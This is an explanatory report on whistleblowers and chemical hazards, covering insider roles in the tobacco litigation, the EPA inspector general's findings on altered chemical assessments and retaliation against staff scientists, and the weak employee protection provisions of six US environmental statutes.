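The law firm took a serious risk. Some of Walburn's partners thought the case was futile, and Philip Morris said in court that it was spending $1.2 million a week on tobacco litigation. But the firm won and later put $30 million of its fees into a charitable foundation. The New Jersey firm ran out of money and gained nothing, though neither firm faced the risk of jail that Williams did.

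### Whether insiders were marginal

Insiders did not start the big state lawsuits. A lawyer suggested the Mississippi case to the state's attorney general in 1993, and Richard Scruggs was working on it by the end of that year, before he met Williams. Minnesota's lawyers had begun their research several years earlier. The main changes were in the legal argument and the money. Juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke, but a state that paid their medical bills had made no such choice. About sixty lawyers who had grown rich from other cases each agreed to put $100,000 a year into a joint fund for a separate class action.

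The argument that insiders told the lawyers what to request also has limited support. Jeffrey Wigand probably told the FDA what to ask for. But in Minnesota, apart from the clue about the indexes, the best advice came from Edell, an outside lawyer, and the best guide to the files was the indexes themselves. Walburn naturally thinks well of her own team's work, but she had no obvious reason to exaggerate what Edell or Williams contributed.

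Insiders were only part of the reason the industry's winning record ended. In March 1996, Liggett became the first company to pay. A New York Review of Books review of Peter Pringle's history of the litigation attributes this to the fear of ruinous verdicts felt by Liggett's new owner. That August, the Florida smoker whose lawyer had used Williams's papers won his case. Philip Morris's market value fell by $12 billion the next day, and the settlement talks that Scruggs had already begun in secret sped up. A higher court overturned the verdict in 1998, but Florida's Supreme Court restored it in 2000.

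The insiders also played an important part. The Florida verdict is good evidence that the leak brought a national settlement closer. The 39,000 documents cannot have done so, because they came out ten months after the June 1997 deal. The documents may not have decided the Minnesota case either, since Walburn said her side was ready to finish the trial without them.

Mississippi's lawyers, Scruggs among them, mocked Minnesota's search and urged the state to settle. They probably already had enough to make the companies pay. But if Minnesota had settled then, the public would have learned much less about the other companies, and the Justice Department would have had a harder case to prove. Most of the archive came from discovery, although insiders helped get the companies to negotiate.

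### What discovery requires

Discovery requires a plaintiff who has been injured and can connect the injury to the company. Robert Bilott's case against DuPont began with a farmer who could see his cows dying, but few people would sue over a chemical in their blood that they had never heard of.

The claimant must also have a claim that a court will recognise, and either money or a lawyer willing to work without pay for years. Walburn's team compared the laws of all fifty states and found Minnesota's among the most favourable. Its consumer protection laws did not require the state to prove that smokers had relied on the companies' false statements. The company must also be within reach of the courts. Rothmans International had no significant cigarette business in the United States, so the states never sued it, and its papers entered the archives only if it had sent them to a company the states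 did sue. Even when these conditions are met, a claimant can accept a settlement that keeps the documents secret.

Court-ordered disclosure also requires that the documents still exist. BAT staff and lawyers discussed a "spring clean" of loose papers in 1986, before lawyers reviewed the files. A Philip Morris research director wrote a note about shipping documents to Cologne and destroying important letters sent to his home. When Minnesota's lawyers asked him about it under oath, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. An R.J. Reynolds memo contained an offer to remove research reports from the files if this would help in court. According to Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*, nothing presented on the day the memo came up in court suggested that the company had done so. American Tobacco never fully obeyed orders to produce documents, and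 the resulting penalties of $500,000 were trivial compared with a settlement of billions.

When a company stops research, few documents are left to find. R.J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. Court-ordered disclosure could reveal the early finding of lung damage in mice, but not what the scientists would have found next. The scientists themselves were best placed to describe the tests they had planned.

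Finally, discovery is slow. In 1960 a jury rejected a claim against R.J. Reynolds over the cancer of a smoker named Lartigue, and the judge thought the jury had not believed that smoking caused it. The company had a 1953 survey in its files by one of its scientists, Claude Teague, who concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Teague drew on published studies, so the jury could have heard the science from someone else. But it could have learned that the company's own scientist found the evidence persuasive only if an insider had told the family's lawyers.

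## Official investigations of EPA scientists' claims that chemical risk assessments were altered

In June 2021 four EPA scientists accused their managers of making new chemicals look safer than the evidence justified. As federal employees, they had legal rights that Richard Purdy at 3M and Glenn Evers at DuPont lacked. They could also complain to the EPA's inspector general, whose office investigates the agency from within but receives separate funding from Congress. In reports issued in 2024, the inspector general found that managers had retaliated against three scientists, but did not determine whether the managers had been wrong about the chemicals.

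### How the EPA reviews a new chemical

A company needs the EPA's permission to put a new chemical on the US market. The agency has 90 days to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk and, if it does, must regulate it. A human health assessor identifies the harm the chemical might do to workers, consumers and the public.

The assessor often has almost no test data on a new chemical, so they look for an analogue, an existing chemical with a similar structure that has already been tested. The assessor then takes a "point of departure" from the analogue's studies, which is the lowest dose that harmed the test subjects or, if no dose did, the highest dose tested. The lower this dose, the more dangerous the new chemical looks. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) on one of the scientists says that staff had no written guidance for choosing an analogue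 and relied partly on professional judgement. Two competent toxicologists could therefore reach very different conclusions in good faith.

Although the EPA hardly ever bans a new chemical, the assessor's findings affect the conditions the agency sets and the warnings on the Safety Data Sheet, which employers must make available to workers. The EPA completed 3,830 reviews between June 2016 and November 2022 without keeping any chemical off the market, according to PEER (Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility), the nonprofit that represented the scientists.

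Until 2016 the EPA fully assessed only about a fifth of new chemicals. Congress then required it to assess all of them within the same 90 days, but the division got no extra staff. Managers testified that nobody could meet the deadline. As late cases piled up, political appointees pressed the managers to move faster, which one manager described as "pushing us like animals in a farm". Companies could dispute a finding for as long as they liked, so assessors who found fewer hazards finished sooner.

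### What the scientists alleged

Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher, Elyse Osterweil and William Irwin described their cases to The Intercept (2021), which also saw dozens of internal emails and other documents.

Phillips had assessed a cleaning product with an ingredient that caused miscarriages and birth defects in rats. The day after he finished, a company representative who had recently worked in his division met his supervisor and several colleagues. The next day, without telling him, someone uploaded a new version of the assessment that omitted the miscarriages and birth defects. He complained and got some of the information restored, but the Safety Data Sheet never included the warning. In another case, he calculated that exposure would be more than 15,000 times the safe level. A colleague wrote a replacement assessment, concluding that the risk was only slight and that workers could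 manage it with protective gear.

Gallagher said that supervisors asked her to describe harm to rat fetuses as harm to their mothers, and that she refused. She said that after she left the team, a former supervisor had someone replace PFOA, the chemical DuPont used to make Teflon, with a less toxic analogue in her assessment of a related compound. She estimated that the change understated the risk 33-fold. Osterweil said that after some rats died from a single dose of a chemical, her supervisor suggested looking at the data again because "maybe the hazards will go away". Irwin said that a science adviser shouted at him about how angry a company was with his assessment, and that he responded by adding cancer to the list of hazards.

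Kyla Bennett, PEER's science policy director, told The Intercept that "we don't know why people did what they did" and that some managers might have been under pressure themselves.

The four scientists lost their anonymity within a day. PEER had sent the complaint, with their names on it, to the inspector general and the head of the EPA's chemicals office. The next day another official forwarded it to everyone named in it, including the managers the scientists had accused. In the same email, she wrote that the four were probably entitled to whistleblower protection.

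### One assessment, before and after

The EPA Office of Inspector General documented one change particularly well. It reported that Irwin's draft classified a new chemical as toxic to reproduction because of a study of one of its metabolites, a substance the body turns it into. He rejected a study of a different analogue because the laboratory had given it to the animals in arachis (peanut) oil. The analogue and the oil were both esters, which the same enzymes break down. Irwin argued that the oil would compete for those enzymes, so the animals would convert less of the analogue and the study would understate its toxicity.

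In January 2020 the deputy director of the toxics office called the draft "disappointing" and suggested that the assessor had chosen the metabolite to get an extremely cautious number. The company objected in February. A second report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, apparently about the same chemical, says that another assessor took over the case, agreed with the original finding and defended it to the company in June. In July the office's senior science adviser told the company that its points were valid, and in August that the EPA would remove reproductive toxicity from the chemical's warnings. The final assessment, in February 2021, used the analogue tested in oil and omitted reproductive and developmental toxicity.

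The adviser testified that he disagreed with Irwin about whether the oil could hide toxic effects. Further animal tests could probably settle that question, but the inspector general did not try to settle it. Neither report names the chemical, so outside toxicologists can't check who was right. The managers had a stronger case in another dispute about oil, in which they asked why the assessor was relying on a poor study of an analogue when there was plenty of data on the new chemical itself.

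The reports confirm that managers overrode hazard findings after companies complained. That isn't necessarily misconduct, since someone at the agency has to make the final decision, but the EPA had no procedure for recording or resolving these disagreements. The deputy director and the adviser were outside the assessors' chain of command, and they edited the drafts without ordering anyone to accept the changes.

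PEER had also asked the inspector general to look for assessments that managers had altered without their authors' knowledge. When the retaliation reports came out in September 2024, ProPublica wrote that the inspector general's office was expected to report on the scientific allegations later.

### Which retaliation complaints succeeded

The inspector general published five reports, because a fifth scientist had complained in August 2021. Each scientist first had to show that a manager had known of the dissent and had acted soon enough afterwards to suggest a connection. The EPA then had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the dissent. The inspector general found that five of the 28 acts the scientists complained about were retaliation.

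| Scientist | Upheld | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin | Lower mark for his work on new chemicals; transfer | Unanswered overtime request; three posts he did not get; harassment |
| Gallagher | Lower rating; no performance award | Transfer; less work on a side project; a post she did not get; harassment |
| Phillips | Lower rating | Transfer; a post he did not get; harassment |
| Unnamed scientist | None | Withheld promotion; extra duties; harassment |
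| Unnamed scientist | None | Three performance reviews; refused leave; a temporary post; two redacted acts; harassment |

The evidence was strongest in Gallagher's case. In June 2020 she objected to a proposal to classify an effect on the fetus as an effect on the mother, and colleagues and managers at a meeting agreed with her. Even so, the senior science adviser suggested letting her write the assessment and "build the record" of her performance. Managers later asked her supervisor whether the agency could demote her. The supervisor gave her a lower rating, partly for late work, but could not document any late assignment unconnected to a scientific disagreement.

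The finding on transfers was weaker than the public allegations. Managers moved Irwin after the adviser wrote that some people "should not be in the same branch". But Gallagher had asked for different work because she was unhappy on the team. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that Phillips's supervisor had planned since at least January 2020 to return him to the work he was hired for, and that Phillips had thanked the supervisor for the move. PEER's *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) says the scientists were passed over for jobs, but the inspector general rejected every such claim.

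The harassment claims failed because rudeness does not normally count as a "personnel action", the kind of decision about someone's job that the law covers. The reports quote managers calling the scientists "piranhas" and "pot stirrers", and the inspector general did not conclude that the scientists had invented the rudeness.

The EPA Office of Inspector General also rejected all the claims of two scientists. In one case, the supervisor who criticised the scientist's writing had also helped to strengthen a memo defending a hazard finding. In the other, the office found a record of missed deadlines, some of which were unrelated to scientific disagreement.

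### The managers' defence and the remedy

Managers thought the assessors were far too cautious. The deputy director, who declined to be interviewed, had complained in a message that they were "trying to indict every chemical". In response to the findings on Irwin and Phillips, management said it had judged their overall performance, including whether they met deadlines set by law. It added that the EPA's guidance on handling scientific dissent did not appear until October 2020.

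The point about deadlines is reasonable, because an assessor who argues over every case delays the others. But Phillips's supervisor had not tracked how many of his cases were late or by how much. The guidance also came out a month before the supervisors issued the written ratings.

The EPA blamed the first Trump administration's political appointees and told ProPublica that the workplace had since been "transformed". But the scientists said that pressure from industry had continued under President Biden.

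The inspector general could only recommend that the EPA's administrator take corrective action. The head of the chemicals office, Michal Freedhoff, promised refresher training for managers and said her office was considering whether to do more. By then, three of the career officials named in the complaints had left the EPA, and the agency had set up two internal councils to advise on science policy.

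Only Irwin's rating violated a statute. His supervisor had called him "unhinged" after he complained of harassment, and the Whistleblower Protection Act protects such complaints. When a supervisor breaks that law, the agency's head must propose suspending the supervisor for at least three days. The other four acts broke only the EPA's scientific integrity policy, which extends the law's protection to scientists who disagree with their managers but is much easier to change than a statute. The inspector general noted that the policy did not specify whether the suspension rule applied to violations of it.

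### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most executive branch employees. It protects them if they disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or rule, serious mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They don't have to be right, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably agree with them. The danger they report can be one that no rule forbids yet.

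Courts have limited that clause. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper that her force had too few officers to keep people safe. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011. But the test suits warnings about police shortages better than warnings about chemicals that may cause cancer decades later, because it gives weight to how soon the harm might happen.

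Whether deleting a hazard from a chemical assessment would count as a substantial and specific danger was not decided in the EPA reports and is still unclear. The inspector general found that Irwin and Gallagher made a protected disclosure when they complained that managers had held scientific disagreements against them in their ratings, which would break an agency rule.

Federal employees can also complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation. The office can take a case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal that can order reinstatement and back pay. If the office closes the case or has not acted within 120 days, employees can take the case to the board themselves. The board had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, so it could not have given the four scientists a final ruling when they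 complained.

Scientists in private companies had no protection as broad. Separate environmental statutes gave some of them narrower protection, with deadlines as short as the thirty days Purdy would have had. Career federal employees can usually appeal a dismissal, while George Geary's employer did not need a good reason to fire him. The Act also treats enforcing a nondisclosure agreement as a personnel action, so an agency that did to a whistleblower what Brown & Williamson did to Jeffrey Wigand would be breaking the law. An EPA scientist can show a company's trade secrets to the inspector general, but risks prosecution for giving them to a reporter, which the Act does not protect.

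Those rights seem to have made a difference. Phillips, Gallagher and Irwin all still worked at the EPA when the reports came out, more than three years after they complained. They had still suffered for complaining, and Phillips told ProPublica that he had lost sleep and dreaded going to work.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, within a week of returning to office, President Trump fired the EPA's inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, along with those of many other agencies. O'Donnell's former office continued its work, and in September 2025 its staff listed 15 unresolved problems at the EPA, including the lack of a clear way to report scientific concerns about political appointees. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 19 oversight products between October 2025 and March 2026.

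Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A judge reinstated him, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect in March, and he dropped his case. Trump also fired Cathy Harris, a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. After the Supreme Court allowed her removal to stand while she challenged it, the board again could not decide appeals until the Senate confirmed a new member that October. Its administrative judges could still hear cases, but an agency that lost could appeal and leave the employee waiting.

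At the end of June 2025, a group of EPA employees published a letter accusing the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters and creating a culture of fear. The EPA put about 140 signatories on leave, accusing them of undermining the administration's agenda, and later fired some and suspended others. The Act may not help them much, because it excludes disagreement with a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes that the disclosure shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. The signatories can also rely on the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private employers.

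The change with the widest potential reach is a February 2026 final rule that created Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career staff whose work influences policy. The government expected to move about 50,000 jobs into this category, and people in them would lose the right to appeal a dismissal to the board. The Whistleblower Protection Act has always excluded jobs that the government exempts from ordinary hiring rules because they involve making policy. Agencies must write their own rules against retaliation for the new category, but employees would have to rely on the agency they were accusing to enforce those rules.

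A toxicologist's chemical assessments inform regulatory decisions, though it isn't obvious that the toxicologist makes policy. Phillips had worried about a change like this in 2024, saying the government might fire him and replace him with a non-scientist.

Complaints like those of 2021 have continued. In June 2026, *Trump officials pressuring agency to approve risky products in absurd tests* (Raw Story, 2026) cited a CNN report in which current and former career staff of the same chemicals office said political appointees were pressing scientists to play down risks. The EPA also has less independent science to counter such pressure. In 2025 it replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office, according to *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026).

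## Employee protection provisions in US environmental and toxic substances statutes

Scientists at private companies who disclose a chemical hazard must rely on an employee protection provision, the section of a statute that forbids retaliation and sets out where to complain and what an employee can win. Between 1972 and 1980 Congress wrote such provisions into six environmental laws: the Clean Water Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act, the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Solid Waste Disposal Act, the Clean Air Act and the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of contaminated sites. Under all six, employees have 30 days to complain of retaliation. Congress has since passed much stronger provisions for nuclear plants, publicly traded companies, consumer products and food, but has barely changed these six.

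### Who can complain, and about what

According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Whistleblower Protection Provisions of Six Environmental Statutes* (2021), all six laws apply to private employers, and all except the Clean Water Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act also apply to federal agencies. The EPA scientists who assess new chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act therefore can't use its employee protection provision. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates the complaints, counts former employees and job applicants as employees, but independent contractors may have no claim. In 2004 the department's review board rejected a nuclear case because the man bringing it owned a firm that supplied workers to the plant, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Tyrone Hayes, who studied atrazine under a research contract, would probably have had the same problem.

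The Toxic Substances Control Act forbids an employer to punish an employee for starting a proceeding under the Act, testifying in one, or assisting "in any other action to carry out the purposes of this Act" (text reprinted in OSHA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). The Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act have nearly the same wording. The Clean Water Act and the Solid Waste Disposal Act mention only starting a proceeding and testifying. The Superfund law also mentions giving information to a state or the federal government.

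None of the six laws, read literally, clearly protects a scientist who only tells her boss about a hazard. The Labor Department has long read them to include internal complaints, but in 1984 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a similar provision for nuclear workers did not protect complaints made within the company. Congress added internal complaints to the nuclear statute in 1992. For environmental cases, the department's review board declared in 1996 that internal complaints counted in every federal circuit, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. That broad reading is less secure than it was, because the wording of the six laws hasn't changed and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

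Employees don't have to be right about the hazard or have good motives to be protected. In a 2004 case, a man had complained about a painting operation mainly because the spray was damaging his car. The board held that he did not have to prove the fumes broke a legal limit. In a 1995 case under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Secretary of Labor wrote that if a complaint also served the employee's "own selfish agenda, so be it". Under that rule, much of what Brown & Williamson said about Jeffrey Wigand's character would have been irrelevant.

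To be protected, an employee must actually believe that something is wrong, and the belief must be reasonable for someone with the same training. OSHA gives the example of a new teacher who suspects lead in his school's water. The principal tells him that tests have shown the water to be safe. If he then speaks to the media and gives parents a flyer, the law doesn't protect him, because his belief is no longer reasonable. The same reasoning could be dangerous in a chemical company, where an employee often can't check what management says about the data. Kris Hansen accepted the assurance of 3M's medical director that PFOS was harmless, so she might have lacked the belief the law requires.

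The laws also exclude anyone who deliberately breaks an environmental rule without the employer's direction, and they give employees little right to stop a hazard themselves. A safety coordinator at the manufacturer Parker-Hannifin shut down and padlocked an evaporator that treated hazardous wastewater after managers told him he had no authority to do so. The company suspended and later dismissed him. In 2015 the board upheld a ruling that the law did not protect his actions.

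### From complaint to court

The government's online collection of federal rules sets out the procedure, in eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions*:

1. The employee complains to OSHA, in writing or orally, within 30 days of learning of the employer's decision.
2. OSHA sends the complaint to the EPA and to the employer, which has 20 days to respond. OSHA should issue its findings within 30 days of the complaint.
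3. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. An administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department, then hears the case from the beginning.
4. Either side has 10 business days to ask the department's Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision. The board has 30 days to decide whether to take the case.
5. The loser can appeal to a federal court, usually within 60 days.

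The 30 days for filing a complaint run from the day the employer announces its decision, not the last day of work. An employee given five weeks' notice would lose the right to complain before the job ended. The department can extend the deadline in limited circumstances, such as when the employer has misled the employee, but usually not because the employee didn't know about the law. Nuclear employers must post a notice explaining these rights, and if they don't, the deadline may not apply. The six environmental laws have no such rule.

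Under the rules, a final decision is also due within 90 days of the complaint. But if everyone uses the time allowed, the steps before the board accepts a case take 104 days, not counting the time the judge takes to decide. Actual delays have been far longer. In October 1986, a judge ruled for Carolyn Larry, who worked for the power company Detroit Edison, but the Secretary of Labor did not order any relief until June 1991. Her case fell under the nuclear law, which Congress later changed because of such delays. Under the environmental laws, an employer can still suspend OSHA's entire order by objecting to it.

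An employee who wins can get the job back, along with lost pay, compensation and legal costs. Only the Toxic Substances Control Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act also allow exemplary damages, which punish the employer. If the employer ignores a final order, the Department of Labor can sue to enforce it, but the employee can do so only under the Clean Air Act. None of these remedies deals with the hazard, though sending the complaint to the EPA tells the regulator about it.

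### How much the employee must prove

Employers accused of retaliation usually say they had another reason. Under the six environmental laws, the employee must show that the disclosure was a "motivating factor" in the employer's decision. The employer still wins if it shows, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision anyway. This test comes from a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher who publicly criticised a school policy.

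Nuclear workers have had an easier test since 1992. They only have to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. The EPA had to meet the same standard when the inspector general investigated its treatment of the chemical assessors.

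DuPont said Glenn Evers had lost his job in a restructuring. If his complaints had played some part, but the evidence made it 60% likely that he would have lost the job anyway, DuPont would win under the environmental test. It would probably lose under the nuclear test, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. Companies reorganise often, and it is hard for dismissed employees to find out why particular people were chosen.

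### What later laws repaired

| Law | Deadline | Employee's burden | Employer's burden | When the employee can go to a federal trial court | Ban on waivers or forced arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six environmental laws | 30 days | Motivating factor | More likely than not | Never | Neither |
| Nuclear law, as amended in 1992 and 2005 | 180 days | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing | After 1 year without a final decision | Neither |
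| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as amended in 2010 | 180 days | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing | After 180 days without a final decision | Both |
| Consumer product law of 2008 | 180 days | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing | After 210 days without a final decision, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings | Neither |
| Food safety law passed in 2010 | 180 days | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing | After 210 days without a final decision, or within 90 days of OSHA's findings | Waivers only |

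The nuclear provision was originally much like the environmental ones. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) explains what Congress wanted to fix in it. William Ford, a congressman from Michigan, said the new burden of proof would give whistleblowers greater protection. Larry was one of his constituents, and he cited her case to support reinstating employees as soon as they win before a judge, without waiting for the final decision. Congress also extended the provision to contractors at government nuclear sites, after a court dismissed a case because the employee worked for one.

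The 1992 amendments also helped employers by requiring the department to reject a nuclear complaint without investigating if the employee can't make a basic case, or if the employer already has clear and convincing evidence to support its position. Ford said the first ground for rejection was meant to reduce frivolous claims.

The longer deadline has a more obvious purpose. Someone who has just lost a job may need more than 30 days to find a lawyer and work out which law applies, especially since some of these laws cover only one kind of pollution.

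Another way to address delay is to let employees take their cases from a slow agency to federal court. Congress gave nuclear workers this right in 2005, but OSHA (2011) noted that the change did not apply to environmental complaints, so employees who file those can't threaten a company with a jury trial. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer, had raised safety concerns at the Hanford nuclear waste site in Washington state. In 2014 an appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Berzon, that he could have a jury trial, and his employer settled the next year for $4.1 million.

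The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. They at first had only 90 days to file a complaint, and courts let employers force them into arbitration, a private process that usually has no jury and leaves little public record. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and made clauses that required arbitration of these complaints unenforceable, along with any waiver of employees' rights under the Act.

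Congress has had opportunities to give chemical workers the same protections. It overhauled the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 but left the 30-day deadline in place.

### Whether Wigand had any federal protection

Brown & Williamson dismissed Wigand on 24 March 1993, a few months after he had objected to coumarin in its pipe tobacco. If one of the environmental laws had applied, he would have had until 23 April to file a complaint with the Labor Department. The department would probably have treated his objection as protected even though he made it internally.

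The Toxic Substances Control Act excludes tobacco and tobacco products from its definition of "chemical substances". Wigand's lawyer could have argued that coumarin was an ordinary chemical until the company mixed it into tobacco. That argument would probably have failed, because Wigand had objected to what smokers were inhaling, not to how the company handled the chemical. The Consumer Product Safety Act also excludes tobacco, and it had no employee protection provision until 2008. The federal workplace safety law protects people who complain about dangers to workers, not customers. Congress did not pass Sarbanes-Oxley until 2002, nine years after Wigand was fired.

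The company sued Wigand for breach of contract on 21 November 1995. If the lawsuit counted as a new act of retaliation, he would have had until 21 December to complain, but he would still have needed a law that covered tobacco.

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 does not seem to have added specific protection for tobacco industry whistleblowers. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2024) has no entry for it. The Act requires tobacco companies to give the FDA their newer research on health effects, so an employee might discover that a company was illegally withholding a study, yet have no specific federal protection for reporting it. The food safety law that amended the same FDA statute about eighteen months later protects only employees of businesses that handle food.

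A cigarette scientist in Wigand's position today would have to rely mainly on state law. If the company were listed in the United States, the scientist could also argue under Sarbanes-Oxley that hiding the hazard had misled shareholders. This argument might work if the hazard could lead to ruinous lawsuits, but it would depend on the harm to shareholders rather than the risk of cancer.

### What Purdy would have had to file

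Richard Purdy thought 3M was failing to report the risks of PFOS to the EPA as the Toxic Substances Control Act required. The act covered his concern because PFOS was a chemical substance. He emailed his resignation on 28 March 1999, so if 3M had forced him out, he would have had to complain to OSHA by 27 April. He returned to work within weeks and left for good in February 2000, which would have given him a second deadline in March.

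The Labor Department did not accept oral complaints at the time, so Purdy would have needed to write one. It would have had to allege four things:

- **He had made a protected disclosure.** This was easy, because he had pressed 3M to report the risk and had sent his resignation letter to the EPA.
- **3M knew about it.** 3M could hardly have denied this.
- **3M had acted against him.** This was the main difficulty, since 3M had not dismissed or demoted him and had asked him to stay. He would have had to argue that conditions were so bad that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave.
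- **3M had done so because of the disclosure.** He could point to his disagreements with managers, but first he needed an act of retaliation to connect them to.

A later nuclear case suggests that Purdy would have found it hard to rely on his resignation itself. Two reactors had shut down automatically, and the plant's managers wanted to restart them within 12 hours. Hoffman, an assistant operations manager, thought this was unsafe and resigned by email, although by then the company had extended the target to 24 hours. In 2013 the review board upheld a finding that his resignation was not protected, because his belief that the company would restart the reactors unsafely was not reasonable. Purdy had better grounds for his belief, having waited three months for an analysis that nobody did, but that alone would not have meant he was forced out.

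Purdy would probably have lost even if he had filed on time, because employee protection provisions only cover retaliation, and 3M had mostly ignored his warnings rather than punishing him for them.

If 3M had instead fired him on 28 March for writing to the EPA, he would have had a strong case. If he had filed on the last possible day, the statute would have required OSHA to finish investigating by 27 May and the department to issue an order by 26 July. Under the nuclear law, he could have waited until 24 September to file.

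### Contracts and former employees

Brown & Williamson's most effective tool against Wigand was his confidentiality agreement, and none of the six environmental provisions cancels such an agreement. The provisions forbid discrimination in pay and other conditions of employment, which fits a demotion better than a lawsuit against a former employee. A lawsuit can sometimes count as retaliation, and the U.S. Department of Labor includes libel suits in its index of harmful acts by employers. But none of the provisions expressly lets the department stop a case in state court.

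The department has more power over agreements that settle retaliation complaints. It must approve any settlement under three of the laws, which cover toxic substances, air pollution and drinking water, and it has refused to accept terms that stop an employee from giving information to the authorities. The best-known example is another nuclear case, that of Joseph Macktal, an electrician at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. He had agreed in a settlement not to testify voluntarily about the plant's safety, but in 1989 the Secretary of Labor ruled this term void. Wigand's lifelong agreement would not have been subject to such a review even if a suitable law had covered tobacco, because it settled the company's claim against him rather than a retaliation complaint.

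Since 2016, a federal trade secrets law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It gives immunity from trade secret claims but doesn't mention breach of contract, and it doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers.

Courts have been fairly generous to former employees. In 1996 a federal appeals court held, in *Connecticut Light & Power v. Secretary of Labor*, that the nuclear law protected them, and that a company could break that law just by offering a former employee a settlement that restricted his cooperation with the authorities. The next year the Supreme Court read "employees" in the main employment discrimination law to include former ones. Job applicants are less secure, because the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, decided that the nuclear law did not protect them. The Employment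 Law Group criticised that decision and noted that other circuits had assumed applicants were protected. The decision could matter a great deal because someone who has left a company over a hazard will usually need to apply for work elsewhere in the same industry.

### The press

None of the six main provisions mentions the press, and OSHA's guide says only that protected activity "may" include reports to the news media. The clearest decisions again come from nuclear cases. In 1996, in a case against Florida Power & Light, the Secretary of Labor ruled that even a threat to go to the press was protected. Gutierrez, a safety assessor at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, had spoken to newspapers, members of Congress and a campaign group about health and safety problems there, and in 2002 the review board held that all of this was protected.

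The reasoning would probably also apply to the Toxic Substances Control Act, which has the same open-ended phrase about carrying out the law's purposes. It is harder to apply to the Clean Water Act, which lacks that phrase. Some newer laws are stricter about who may receive a disclosure. Sarbanes-Oxley lists the permitted recipients, and journalists are not among them. In 2011 a federal appeals court therefore held that it did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed after they gave information to a Seattle newspaper.

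In 1986 Congress added a broader rule to the Toxic Substances Control Act, in a section on asbestos in schools. It forbids education authorities to punish someone for giving information about a potential violation "to any other person". The section, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Toxic Substances Control*, also allows 90 days to complain. A school employee who tells a reporter about asbestos therefore has clearer protection than a chemist who tells a reporter about PFOS.

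### Hazards that break no rule

It is unclear how far the six laws protect employees who warn about hazards that break no law. OSHA first tells its investigators that employees are protected if they report what they reasonably believe is an environmental hazard. But it requires a reasonable belief that someone is violating an environmental law when it discusses the teacher. A scientist who discovers that an unregulated chemical is toxic might meet the first test but not the second.

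Selling a toxic chemical may be legal, but the duty to report substantial risks makes it illegal to hide evidence of such a risk from the EPA. The scientist can therefore complain about the hiding, as Purdy more or less did.

The duty doesn't cover everything a chemical company makes, because the Toxic Substances Control Act excludes pesticides, food additives and tobacco. Other laws regulate them, but the Congressional Research Service's list has no entry for the main federal pesticide law. An American toxicologist who raised Jon Heylings's concerns about paraquat would therefore have had no employee protection provision written for pesticides. Evers would have had trouble too, because the FDA had regulated DuPont's packaging coating as a substance that could get into food. The food safety law might have helped him if a court had agreed that a maker of packaging coatings was in the food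 business, but Congress passed it about eight years after he lost his job.

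## What complaint records and statistical studies show about whistleblower protections

Employees rarely win retaliation complaints under the six environmental laws. In the six fiscal years ending in September 2023, OSHA closed 278 of these complaints and upheld 11. It dismissed 173, the two sides settled 59, and employees withdrew the other 35.

### What happens to complaints

OSHA opened only about 40 environmental cases a year nationwide in that period. The number could be low because employers rarely retaliate over environmental complaints, or because few employees know about the laws and manage to file within 30 days. The case counts can't show which explanation is right.

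The same records allow a comparison with the later laws, which give employees 180 days to complain and an easier burden of proof:

| Law | Closed | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Taken to federal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six environmental laws | 278 | 11 (4.0%) | 59 (21%) | 173 | 35 | 0 |
| Nuclear law | 159 | 2 (1.3%) | 43 (27%) | 91 | 17 | 6 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1.1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 | 83 | 89 |
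| Consumer product law | 25 | 0 | 3 (12%) | 18 | 2 | 2 |
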